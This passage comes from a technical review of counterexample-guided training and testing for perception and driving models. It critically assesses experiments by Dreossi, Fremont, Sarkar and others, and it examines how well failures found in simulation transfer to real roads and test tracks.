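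They then searched for failures with four samplers: uniform, Halton, cross-entropy, and uniform with a minimum distance of 0.5 between scene descriptions. The minimum distance rarely matters, because descriptions with different backgrounds are already at least 1 apart. With each sampler, they collected 1,500 failures, added half to the training set and kept the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed failures from all four samplers. For comparison, they trained another detector with standard augmentation, for which they cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training pictures.

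The gains in this table are in percentage points and are averaged over the five test sets of failures. The last column gives precision and recall on the failures found by uniform sampling. All results are averages of five experiments.

| Added to the training data | Precision gain | Recall gain | Uniformly sampled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.62 / 0.74 |
| Standard augmentation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
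| Failures, uniform | 14.4 | 14.6 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
| Failures, Halton | 16.1 | 14.6 | 0.79 / 0.87 |
| Failures, cross-entropy | 16.1 | 6.2 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Failures, minimum distance | 15.0 | 14.3 | 0.75 / 0.86 |

Cross-entropy sampling found the most severe failures, on which the original detector's precision was only 0.37. Training on these failures raised precision as much as training on any other method's pictures, but improved recall much less. The researchers favour Halton sampling and attribute its results to the diversity of its pictures, though it did only slightly better than uniform sampling.

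In a second experiment, they repeated the loop with uniform sampling. In each cycle, they trained four detectors with different numbers of new failures, from 8% to 50% of the original training set, and continued with the best one. The next table gives precision and recall for one detector per cycle:

| Detector | Original test set | Failures of the original detector | Failures after cycle 1 | Failures after cycle 2 |
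|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.70 / 0.80 | – | – |
| Cycle 1 (17% added) | 0.988 / 0.991 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.84 | – |
| Cycle 2 (50% added) | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
| Cycle 3 (17% added) | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.95 |

The third cycle slightly lowered the scores on both older sets of failures. With only 8% added, the third-cycle detector scored 0.71 and 0.86 on the original detector's failures, well below the first-cycle detector's scores. A later cycle can therefore undo part of the progress on an earlier set of failures, which could not happen with the examples in true CEGIS.

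### Test sets made of failures

The original detector scored low on these failures because the researchers kept a picture only if the detector's precision or recall on it was below 0.75. The same detector scored 0.98 on ordinary pictures.

This selection also exaggerates the benefit of retraining. Some failures result from accidents of one training run, such as the random starting weights, rather than from a general weakness. A second detector trained on the same data would get some of these right, and so would appear to be an improvement. If it got half of the uniformly sampled failures entirely right and did no better on the rest, its recall on them would be 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the original detector. That is the same recall as after training on 750 failures.

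The real effect is probably smaller. The detector with standard augmentation was also retrained from the same pictures, and its average gain was only about 5 points. Unless cropping and blurring hurt performance, retraining alone can't easily explain gains of 14 to 16 points in precision.

The more serious gap is that the experiment didn't test adding 750 new pictures chosen without regard to whether the detector failed on them. Standard augmentation alters existing scenes, while the counterexamples contain new combinations of cars, positions and backgrounds. The original training set had only about 43 pictures for each of the 35 backgrounds, so any new scenes might have helped a great deal. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing failures from the benefit of adding new scenes.

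Comparing detectors trained on equal numbers of pictures would also favor the one retrained on counterexamples. Uniform sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 tries, and at that rate the generator has to render about 73,000 pictures to get 750 failures for training. All of these pictures come with correct labels, but the loop discards about 99% of them. Where rendering takes more compute than training, a fairer comparison would be with a detector trained on many of the discarded pictures.

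The scores on the original test set are the better evidence that the loop helped, because the researchers did not choose those pictures based on whether the model failed on them. On that set, the average shortfall in recall fell from 1.6% to 0.3% over three cycles. But the training set also grew, so these scores do not show that pictures the model failed on are better training data than ordinary pictures.

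### Does the error table save effort?

Dreossi and colleagues also used an error table to guide the search. The most frequent car models among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. The researchers suggest that the cars have unusual designs and that the detailed backgrounds cause false alarms. They concentrated the sampler on the features from the table and compared the number of failures in 10,000 tries:

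| Sampler | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Uniform with minimum distance | 96 |
| Uniform | 103 |
| Halton | 287 |
| Guided by the error table | 329 |

The guided search found three times as many failures as uniform sampling but only 15% more than Halton sampling, which needs no table. The count also leaves out the work of finding the failures used to build the table.

The counts are best taken as rough, because some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Halton points and uniform samples cover the same space, so over a long run they should find failures at about the same rate, yet Halton sampling needed far fewer tries. It also took longer, with a reported average of 92 seconds per failure against 30 seconds for uniform sampling. And since a picture with a missed car always fails, the recall of 0.984 on ordinary pictures implies that at least about 1.6% of them fail, not 1%.

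Training on 250 pictures from the guided search gave a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.87 on the uniformly sampled failures, nearly matching the result of training on 750 uniformly sampled failures. The researchers credit the error table with achieving this with a third of the pictures. But the last 500 of the 750 pictures may have added little, with or without a table. In the first cycle of the researchers' loop experiment, adding about 255 uniformly sampled failures gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.80 and 0.91 from adding 750.

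### Search time as a measure of assurance

The search for counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the increasing search time as an informal measure of growing assurance in the model.

This is reasonable under fixed conditions, because if every cycle needs the same number of failures, the time a uniform sampler takes is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The rate would then have fallen to 43% of its original value after one cycle, 23% after two and less than 12% after three. The shortfall in recall on the original test set fell similarly, to 61%, 37% and 19%.

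But a count of tries would be more informative than hours, which also depend on the computer and on how many failures the engineers want. For example, if a detector passes on 10,000 random pictures in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such pictures is below about 0.03%.

A search may also be slow because its method is weak. For the same detector, the guided search found failures three times as often as uniform sampling did. When Boetius and colleagues repaired a classifier of handwritten digits, they first searched for counterexamples with a fast attack algorithm and used a verifier only when the attack found no more. The verifier often found counterexamples that the attack had missed, and the network needed several more repairs.

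Retraining can make failures rarer without making them milder. In the cases where it failed, the detector from the second cycle had an average precision of 0.53 and recall of 0.70, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the original detector. If each remaining failure is more dangerous, a lower failure rate may improve safety less than expected.

Finally, every cycle used the same 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. A detector that memorised them would become harder to fool with this generator but might do no better on a new road. Testing the final detector on a few backgrounds and car models held back from every cycle would show whether this had happened.

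## Training on failures compared with training on varied data

Unlike the 2018 experiment, later studies compare targeted data, which concentrates on known or suspected failures, with broad data, which is spread over the whole abstract feature space. Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's experimental taxiing system, diagnosed its failures, and then tried both kinds of data.

### Testing the taxiing system

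A camera on the plane's right wing looks forward along the runway, and a hand-written controller steers by the network's estimates of the plane's offset and angle. To test more varied situations, the researchers let the plane start up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and relaxed Boeing's requirement, that it always stay within 1.5 metres, to

F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5),

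where F[0,10] stands for "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The plane thus has 10 seconds to reach the 3-metre band around the centreline and must then stay in it until the 30-second run ends.

The Boeing team did not tell the Berkeley testers which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know where to expect gaps. The testers' six-feature Scenic program draws the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes are dry, with six equally likely cloud types, and the rest combine rain with the cloud types that can produce it. The plane starts anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 30 degrees off course. It can reach the centreline in time from every starting position, so every failure is avoidable.

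In about 4,000 random runs, the plane met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The researchers then repeated the failing runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The plane met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures, and retraining the network could in principle prevent them.

Plots of robustness against each feature showed that the network consistently failed in the dim light of early morning, and that the plane veered off completely around 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.

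### The afternoon shadow

When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds. Pictures of the runway are bright and sharp on a clear afternoon, but brightness itself was not the problem, because the network did very well at noon.

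To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a second Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They ran it both as usual and with shadows switched off in the simulator. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is much better evidence than a pattern in an error table, because the two sets of runs differ only in the shadow.

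### New training sets of the same size

The researchers generated new training sets the same size as the original and kept the other training settings unchanged. They drew two broad sets from the six-feature program, one at random and one with Halton points. For a targeted set, they changed only the plane's starting positions. The share of images from the stretch around the intersection, from 1,200 to 1,600 metres, rose from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres, another weak spot, rose from 20% to 35%. The share from the other 1,200 metres fell from 60% to 15%.

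| Training set | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Broad, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad, Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Targeted at two stretches of runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Varied data accounts for 27 of the 31 percentage points gained. It also made performance consistent across times of day and cloud types, so the diagnosis that explained the shadow problem was not needed to fix it, and nobody had generated images specifically for that purpose.

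The intersection did need special attention, since even the network trained on Halton points handled it badly. With the network trained on the targeted set, the plane rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, the targeted network did worse than both broad ones, so it scored higher only because its gains at the intersection outweighed its losses elsewhere.

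The one-point difference between the two broad sets could be due to chance in samples of 4,000 runs. The three-point gain from targeting is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but the paper reports only one network per training set, and retraining on the same data might give a somewhat different score.

Cross-entropy sampling can find the weak stretches automatically. After about 1,200 runs with the first broad network, the sampler drew 79% of its starting positions from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% from between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, 5% from the first 200 metres of the runway and about 1% from everywhere else. It found both stretches the researchers had picked by hand, but concentrated on them much more heavily.

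### Adding failures to a trained network

In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues kept the randomly sampled broad set and added 20% more images to it. They then trained the existing broad network for another 20 passes through the enlarged set:

| Images added | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the broad network before further training) | 82% |
| More broad images | 85% |
| Failures found by cross-entropy sampling | 82% |
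| Intersection images only | 73% |

All three retrained networks had the same amount of extra data and training, so differences in those amounts can't explain why retraining on the targeted images gave worse results. The network retrained on the intersection images performed much worse than it had before retraining.

The proportions do not support the explanation that the added images made up too much of the mix. These images came from a 200-metre stretch, one tenth of the runway. Adding 20 of them to every 100 broad images raises that stretch's share from 10% to 30/120, or 25%. The same stretch also supplied about 25% of the targeted set that scored 86%, since half of that set came from the 400 metres around the intersection.

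Two other differences may matter more. The researchers trained the 86% network from scratch, whereas they trained the 73% network first on broad data and then on a different mix. They also added intersection images to the 73% network's validation set, the images engineers use to monitor training, while the 86% network had a broad validation set. If they used the validation set to choose which version of the network to keep, the added images could have led them to keep one that did well at the intersection and badly elsewhere. The researchers did not test these explanations. They reported that no form of repeated retraining did better than generating a larger training set from scratch.

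### Overlapping cars

Two experiments with Scenic kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced only a small part of it. For the first, Fremont and colleagues started with 5,000 pictures from an existing dataset called "Driving in the Matrix". Its makers had let the computer-controlled driver in Grand Theft Auto V wander around and had taken regular screenshots. The researchers suspected that a detector would struggle when one car partly hides another, so they wrote a program for such scenes and replaced a random 5% of the training pictures with 250 of its outputs. These are the averages of eight training runs:

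| Training set | Precision / recall, original kind of picture | Precision / recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | 72.9% / 37.1% | 62.8% / 65.7% |
| 4,750 screenshots and 250 overlaps | 73.1% / 37.0% | 68.9% / 67.3% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6 points without reducing performance on the original test. If the paper's error margins are standard deviations over the eight runs, this gain is about 2.5 standard errors. The gain in recall is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

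The new pictures differ from the screenshots in composition as well as in the overlap, so any pictures from Scenic might have helped. This is unlikely, because the researchers report that the results held in a similar experiment whose original set also came from a Scenic program.

### One car mistaken for three

The second experiment began with a single error. A detector trained on 4,000 Scenic pictures of one to four cars reported three cars in a picture of one, seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of this scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 pictures from each. Precision was still only 50.5% when they varied the background, so the background was not the main problem. It was 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour. Further variations suggested that the car's closeness and viewing angle also contributed to the error,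 and that its model mattered less when it was close.

They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training pictures, each showing one car, and tested the retrained detectors on 400 general pictures:

| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failure | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars seen at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |
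| Close cars at any angle | 87.4% | 91.6% |

The first row is a fair baseline for broad data, because replacing general pictures with other general pictures would not change the mix. Precision was highest with the broadest description of the failure and lowest with variants of the single picture. The researchers attribute the lower scores to overfitting. Recall fell slightly in every case. The paper gives no margins of error for this table, and precision varied by a few points between runs in the first experiment. The 1.1-point gain in the third row is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The 8.7-point gap between the best and worst replacements is more convincing.

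### Separating missing coverage from shortcuts

Sarkar uses factorial experiments, a method from experimental statistics, to decide what data a model needs. The experimenter varies several features together according to a plan. Five features with two settings each have 32 combinations, but a fractional plan uses only 8 of them. The F statistic then indicates how strongly the model's error depends on each feature.

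The eight-run plan can identify the wrong feature. Three of the features take all eight combinations of their settings. If + and − denote the two settings, the fourth feature's setting is the product of the first and second, and the fifth's is the product of the first and third. The taxiing network's trouble with clouds shows what can happen. Suppose the first feature is the time, the second is the cloud type, and the fourth is the side of the centreline on which the plane starts:

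| Time | Clouds | Starting side | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am (−) | Clear (−) | Right (+) | Better |
| 8 am (−) | Stratus (+) | Left (−) | Worse |
| 2 pm (+) | Clear (−) | Left (−) | Worse |
| 2 pm (+) | Stratus (+) | Right (+) | Better |

The two times look equally good when averaged over the clouds, and so do the two cloud types when averaged over the times. The starting side appears to explain all of the difference in performance, although it had no effect. Sarkar says the plan keeps the features' individual effects unconfounded, but this is true only if the features don't interact in this way.

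Sarkar's own experiments avoid this error because they use balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images instead of eight runs. Sarkar still analyses one feature at a time, which can hide an interaction by averaging over the other features, but acknowledges that settings with many interactions may need a fuller analysis.

The method distinguishes two kinds of gap. If the model does much worse on settings that are rare or absent in its training set, the training set lacks coverage of that feature, and the remedy is to add images with those settings. If coverage is adequate but the error still depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, the model is using a shortcut, and the remedy is to add pairs of images that differ only in that feature. The F statistic is high in both cases, so the engineer also has to know which settings the training set contains to tell them apart.

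To test the method, Sarkar built both kinds of gap into a set of 30,000 simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared in only 5 of 40 orientations. A network trained to classify the shapes got every training image right but scored 49.9% on a balanced test set.

In the audit, orientation had an F of 45.9 and horizontal position only 2.1, even though position perfectly predicted the shape in training. Averaging over the shapes probably hid most of the effect of position. A network that relies on position gets squares wrong on the right and hearts wrong on the left, so its average error is about the same everywhere. Size had an F of 5.8, also statistically significant, and should have counted as a shortcut under the stated rules, but Sarkar did not treat it as one. The audit therefore detected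 the two planted problems without clearly singling them out.

Sarkar then trained the network further with 3,000 additional images of different kinds:

| Additional images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted, with a penalty for responding to position | 75.1% |
| Targeted | 79.0% |
| Broad, random | 82.4% |
| Broad, domain randomisation | 85.1% |

Domain randomisation means varying irrelevant features widely. Both broad sets were drawn from the same full balanced space, yet their scores differ by 2.7 points, so the 3.4-point gap between targeted and random images is not conclusive. Still, the audit gave no advantage over sampling from the whole space.

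The way Sarkar generated the targeted images may explain this. Under the method's rules, the 2,000 images with new orientations keep the training set's values for every other feature, so squares remain on the left. The other 1,000 images form pairs that break the link between shape and position, probably in the old orientations. In that case, no additional image combines a new orientation with an unusual position. About 58% of the balanced test images have both, because 35 of the 40 orientations are new and two thirds of the positions do not match the shape. Correcting one feature at a time can therefore leave most pairs of features uncovered.

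Sarkar regards the broad scores as an ideal reference because engineers usually cannot sample a perfectly balanced space. This is true of recorded photographs, but with a simulator that can vary every feature, engineers can sample a balanced space as easily as a targeted one.

In a second test, a network labelled each pixel of simple scenes after training on 500 scenes in which only the objects' material varied. Its mean intersection over union was 0.948. Adding 100 targeted scenes raised this to 0.9995, and adding 100 broad ones raised it to 1.000, so the task was too easy to show which kind of data helps more. With the added penalty, the score was 0.998, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that suppressing one shortcut makes the network rely more on other features. But F is a ratio, so it can also be very high when a nearly perfect network makes its few errors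 at one camera angle.

### When each kind of data should win

A simple calculation shows why some extra hard scenes can help while too many do harm. Suppose that 10% of the scenes a model meets in use are hard. After training on n images of a kind, its error rate is 45/n on hard scenes and 5/n on easy ones, and neither kind of training image helps with the other. These figures are invented. With 1,000 training images in total, the results are:

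| Hard images in training | Error on hard scenes | Error on easy scenes | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 950 | 4.7% | 10% | 9.5% |

Under these assumptions, the best number of images of each kind is proportional to √(pk), where p is the kind's share in use and k is the constant in its error rate (45 or 5). Here pk is the same for both kinds, so an even split is best. A broad set is a compromise that an engineer can build without knowing k. Targeting hard scenes can work better, but only if the engineer has identified them correctly and does not add too many images of them.

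The better choice also depends on the starting dataset. If it has gaps nearly everywhere, broad data can fill most of them at once, as it did for the taxiing network and Sarkar's shapes. If it is already varied but one kind of scene remains hard, the model learns little from most new broad images, and targeted ones should do better. The intersection and the close cars fit this pattern. The advantage of adding targeted images shrinks with a larger budget. With 10,000 images in the invented example, the even split beats the broad set by only 0.3 points instead of 3.2.

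The calculation assumes training from scratch. A network that continues training on a new mix can also get worse at scenes it used to handle, which is called forgetting. Engineers can counter this by including plenty of the old data, though the taxiing network got worse even with its whole broad set still in the mix.

Finally, engineers have to be able to generate what the model lacks. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, tested targeting on the task of outlining camouflaged animals exactly. They sorted unlabelled photographs into 75 groups and measured how unsure the model was about each. They then added 1,000 synthetic images to a base set of 4,447, generating more images like the groups the model was least sure about. The generator painted new backgrounds around existing cut-out animals. Over eight training runs per method, targeting beat random choice by only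 0.0024 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, well within the variation between runs.

Unlike a random set, a targeted set concentrates on a few deliberately chosen groups. To separate the effect of concentration from the effect of choosing particular groups, Dobhal and Singh kept the same uneven quotas but shuffled which group received which. The shuffled sets were about as easy to tell apart from random sets as the targeted sets were, so the difference came from the concentration rather than the choice of groups. Even assigning the quotas by each group's true error on the test set did not measurably improve the model, though the data do not rule out a small benefit of up to 0.0067. Dobhal and Singh advise checking beforehand how much of the error lies between groups rather than within them. If every group contains a similar share of hard images, choosing among groups cannot help much.

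Results on a different task, matching images with captions, instead favor training on failures. *RePair* (2026) reports that synthetic examples built from a model's retrieval errors beat other synthetic data at every dataset size from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, while several of the alternatives stopped improving or got worse. But the alternatives' examples were also constructed differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing failures.

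### Repairing rare groups of photographs

In *SafeFix*, the training data are photographs, so engineers cannot sample the whole space. Xu and colleagues edit training photographs to show weak attribute values, meaning those that occur in fewer than 5% of images and on which accuracy is at least 1 point below average. One task was to recognise whether a person is wearing lipstick, with 80,000 photographs for training and 20,000 for validation. For one network, ResNet-18, the weak values were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

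Adding 1,000 edited images raised this network's accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%, while adding 1,000 images generated from the class label alone raised it to 90.87%. The difference seems to favour targeting, but the second set of images was also generated by a different process, without a filter. A vision transformer reached 87.65% accuracy with targeted images and 87.45% with a method that does not target failures.

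The most informative test used a third network, CLIP, for which yellow hair was a diagnosed weakness and red hair was rare but not a weakness. Adding yellow-haired people raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Adding red-haired people lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points, but some of the other gains, including the overall gain, were comparable to those from adding yellow-haired people. Diagnosis therefore helped with the weak group, but much of the overall improvement did not depend on it. This fits the calculation, since a group that makes up a few percent of the test set can contribute little to overall accuracy.

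The gains for small groups are also based on few photographs. Adding 10,000 edited images raised the share of red-haired people in ResNet-18's training set from 3% to about 14%, and the network got 567 of the 621 red-haired validation photographs right, up from 559. Xu and colleagues chose the weak groups and measured the improvement on the same validation set, which can exaggerate the gains, as in the 2018 experiment.

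The only formal part of this method is its definition of a weak group as a conjunction of attribute values with thresholds for rarity and accuracy. No constraint defines which images are legal.

### Driving systems that retrain on their failures

Two driving systems published in November 2026 repeat the cycle of finding failures, generating data and retraining. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained models that plan a path directly from camera images, so perception is only part of what the models learn. In the main task, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers rebuilt real street scenes from recordings and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian.

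Much of this scenario is formal. A list of parameters specifies the pedestrian's speed, the crossing point and d, the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible. Hard constraints require, for example, that the pedestrian stay hidden for at least 0.7 seconds before that. A car travelling at 4 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a 1-metre safety margin, has 4d − 3 metres in which to stop. It must therefore brake at 8/(4d − 3) metres per second squared, which is 5.7 for d = 1.1 seconds and 1.6 for d = 2. A plan fails if the car's predicted path ever touches the pedestrian. The search for failures is simpler than in VerifAI because it uses only failure rates on 200 fixed test events in four ranges of d, without temporal logic or robustness values.

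These rates set the quotas for the next round of data. Each range receives a share proportional to its failure rate, with a minimum weight of 5%. If the rates were 80%, 50%, 20% and 2%, the shares would be about 52%, 32%, 13% and 3%. The first round is broad, with equal quotas. For the model ReCogDrive, the researchers compared several ways of choosing the later data with the same number of training steps:

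| Quotas after the first round | Collision-free plans |
|---|---|
| Random | 69.1% |
| Equal | 69.1% |
| Failure rates after round 1, never updated | 72.3% |
| Failure rates updated after every round | 75.1% |

Targeting worked better here, as expected from the account above for a model that has already trained on a broad round. The mix was also moderate, with recordings of ordinary driving making up 80% of the training samples and new pedestrian scenes only about 9% to 14%, by the paper's proportions. All the methods generated pedestrian scenes, so the experiment compares ways of dividing a budget within one kind of event. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 71.5% to 78.7%, excludes the two broad results but not the 72.3% result, and it does not account for variation between training runs.

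Luo and colleagues also measured forgetting. After four rounds without any ordinary driving data, 79.6% of ReCogDrive's plans were collision-free, but its error on ordinary driving had risen by 41.3%. When ordinary data made up half the mix, 76.7% of plans were collision-free and the error rose by 4.3%.

Training only on emergencies can also teach a model to brake unnecessarily. The researchers normally pair each emergency with a control scene that has the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they removed these controls from the training data, the share of collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, but the model learned to brake indiscriminately, and its progress in the control scenes relative to an expert driver fell from 67% to 22%.

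Better plans did not always lead to better driving. After five rounds, the share of collision-free plans from another model, AutoVLA, rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when it drove the car in simulation, so that each action changed the next image, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before those rounds. Further training on situations it reached by its own driving cut the collision rate to 12.3%.

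The second system, described in *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), improves a detector that locates objects in 3D from six cameras. In each round, the system selects the 75 validation scenes on which the detector does worst and, for each scene, up to four categories on which it is weak. An agent based on GPT-6 then edits similar training scenes, for example by inserting a motorcycle or changing the weather, and a video generator turns each edited frame into a clip.

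The detector's mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall over all categories, rose from 39.82 to 45.98 after three rounds, with about one synthetic frame for every two real ones. Regenerating the existing training scenes, at nearly one synthetic frame per real one, gave only 41.89. But regenerated scenes contain the same arrangements of objects as before, so they are not broad data. Yao and colleagues also tried choosing the target scenes at random, and the agent then inserted objects in 34% of attempts instead of 97%. They don't report how well a detector trained on the results performed, so much the same baseline is missing as in 2018. The same validation scenes also guide the generation and supply the final score, although the agent never edits them.

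This system follows a similar order of steps to the older loop but has little of its formal content. It has no scenario program to define which scenes are legal or how likely each should be, though geometric checks reject some impossible placements. The labels are estimates, because a vision-language model finds each inserted object in the edited image and a program fits a 3D box to it. When the researchers had the agent plan all its edits in advance, without feedback, the system accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions that had not changed the target area of the image. Keeping such edits would train the detector to find objects that are not there.

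## Whether findings on rendered images hold for real ones

Most of the failures described so far occurred on rendered images. The taxiing network, for example, was given only images of runways drawn by X-Plane. Whether a failure found on a rendered scene recurs in the real one is a separate question from whether training on rendered scenes improves a model's results on real images. A simulator with crude textures may produce failures that never happen on a road, yet its images may still help a detector learn to recognize half-hidden cars.

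The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors the gap can cause. The first is false confidence, which occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and a system that passes in simulation fails on the road. The second is false alarms, which occur when the simulator adds problems of its own and engineers spend time on defects the real system doesn't have.

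Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap, 84 of which deal with perception alone. Researchers can measure the gap in the sensor data, the driving behaviour, the vehicle's dynamics or the safety outcome. Only 61 of the studies measured it in more than one of these ways, and three used all four. There is therefore much more evidence that rendered images differ from real ones than evidence about which differences change a test's result.

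### Appearance, sensors and behaviour

The most obvious difference is that rendered cars, road markings and pedestrians have simpler shapes and surfaces than real ones. A network that relies on fine texture may miss a rendered car that it would detect in a photograph. But a rendered pedestrian with crisp edges may be easier to detect than a real one in a crumpled coat.

Sensor errors can cause failures even when the appearance of the scene stays the same. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tested driving policies in CARLA, the simulator they were trained in, but gave them a noisier view from above, computed from a single camera image, and a different control interface. The most successful policy completed only 8 of 30 drives, and the paper attributes both the collisions and the red-light violations to the noisier view.

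A simulation that leaves out sensor errors can make a system look more effective than it would be on real roads. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) simulated junctions with hidden traffic and found that data from roadside sensors reduced the share of runs with collisions from 78% to 40%. But the simulator supplied the exact positions of the hidden road users, without sensor errors or network delays, so the real benefit could well be smaller.

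Behaviour matters because a drive is a closed loop, in which the car's actions affect what its camera sees next. SMIRK's pedestrians walk in straight lines at constant speed, while real ones hesitate and turn back. Small differences in timing can also change a test's result. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so braking that much later can turn a pass with a 1-metre margin into a collision, even if the detector's output is the same.

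How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on what it is used for. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

### From the simulator to the test track

The most direct check is to stage the simulated scene physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), with a Lincoln MKZ running the Apollo 3.5 driving software. They wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, and used VerifAI to explore 1,294 simulated cases, about 2% of which violated the safety requirement.

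They then selected seven cases to test on the track, ranging from collisions through marginally safe runs to clearly safe ones. The simulation saved the most effort in this selection. If 2% of cases fail, seven picked at random have an 87% chance of including no failure.

On the track, a robotic platform moved the pedestrian target. In 23 runs of the seven cases, the results were:

| In simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
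|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation were safe. The simulation clearly helped predict the track results, since five of the six unsafe track runs came from cases that were unsafe in simulation. The percentages are imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval for the first would extend from about 24% to 91% even if all the runs were independent, and repeated runs of the same case are not.

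Despite the 93.3%, simulation could still miss most real failures, because simulated passes are so much more common than simulated failures. If both percentages held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 or so simulated failures would be real, but about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes would also be failures in reality. These figures probably overstate the problem, since the seven cases deliberately included marginal ones and the 85 is extrapolated from a single track run.

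In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) attributes the car's failure to perception, because Apollo lost track of the pedestrian several times. Getting the same test result in simulation and on the track would not be enough to show this, since a car could hit the pedestrian in simulation because it didn't detect her and on the track because it braked late. To confirm that a perception failure recurs, engineers have to compare the perception model's outputs from both runs.

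*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports the opposite pattern of errors in a robot experiment. The researchers searched for small changes to camera images that make a wheeled robot leave its track. They tested 60 such changes, each twice in simulation, and compared both results with the physical robot's. The physical robot reproduced 58 of the 61 simulated failures, but it also failed in 28 of the 59 cases that passed in simulation.

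The two studies may differ mainly in which environment was harder. The robot failed in 51% of the simulated runs and 72% of the physical comparisons, whereas the car was unsafe in 35% of its track runs in simulation and 26% in reality. The robot had less room to recover on its physical track, a tight U shape, than on its simulated track, a large oval with long straights. The researchers also mention lighting, friction and sensor noise as possible causes of the missed failures. Neither study gives a transfer rate that engineers could apply to another simulator. The robot's image changes were also edits to pixels rather than new scenes.

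### Finding the same scene in recorded data

Track tests are slow, and engineers can't stage every scene safely. Many companies and universities already have large collections of labelled recordings, some of which may contain the scene an engineer wants to test. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find it. The engineer writes the scenario in which the model failed as a Scenic program, searches the recordings for matches, and runs the perception model on the real images.

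The search uses the labels and never looks at the images. For each moment, the labels give the positions and orientations of the objects, the lanes they occupy, and a set of simple behaviours that each object may be performing, such as "follow lane" or "change lane". A stretch of recording matches the program if two conditions hold:

- The program could have generated the first moment as its starting scene.
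- At every later moment, each object's recorded behaviour is one that the program allows in that situation.

In one example, a car follows its lane and moves out when a stationary car is closer than some threshold, which the program draws at random between 1 and 15 metres. The recording has five moments:

| Distance to the stationary car | Program allows | Recording has |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | follow lane | follow lane |
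| 14 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |
| 10 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 6 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 1.4 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |

Between 1 and 15 metres, both behaviours are possible because the labels don't contain the threshold. This recording matches, but it would not have matched if the car had changed lanes at 20 metres.

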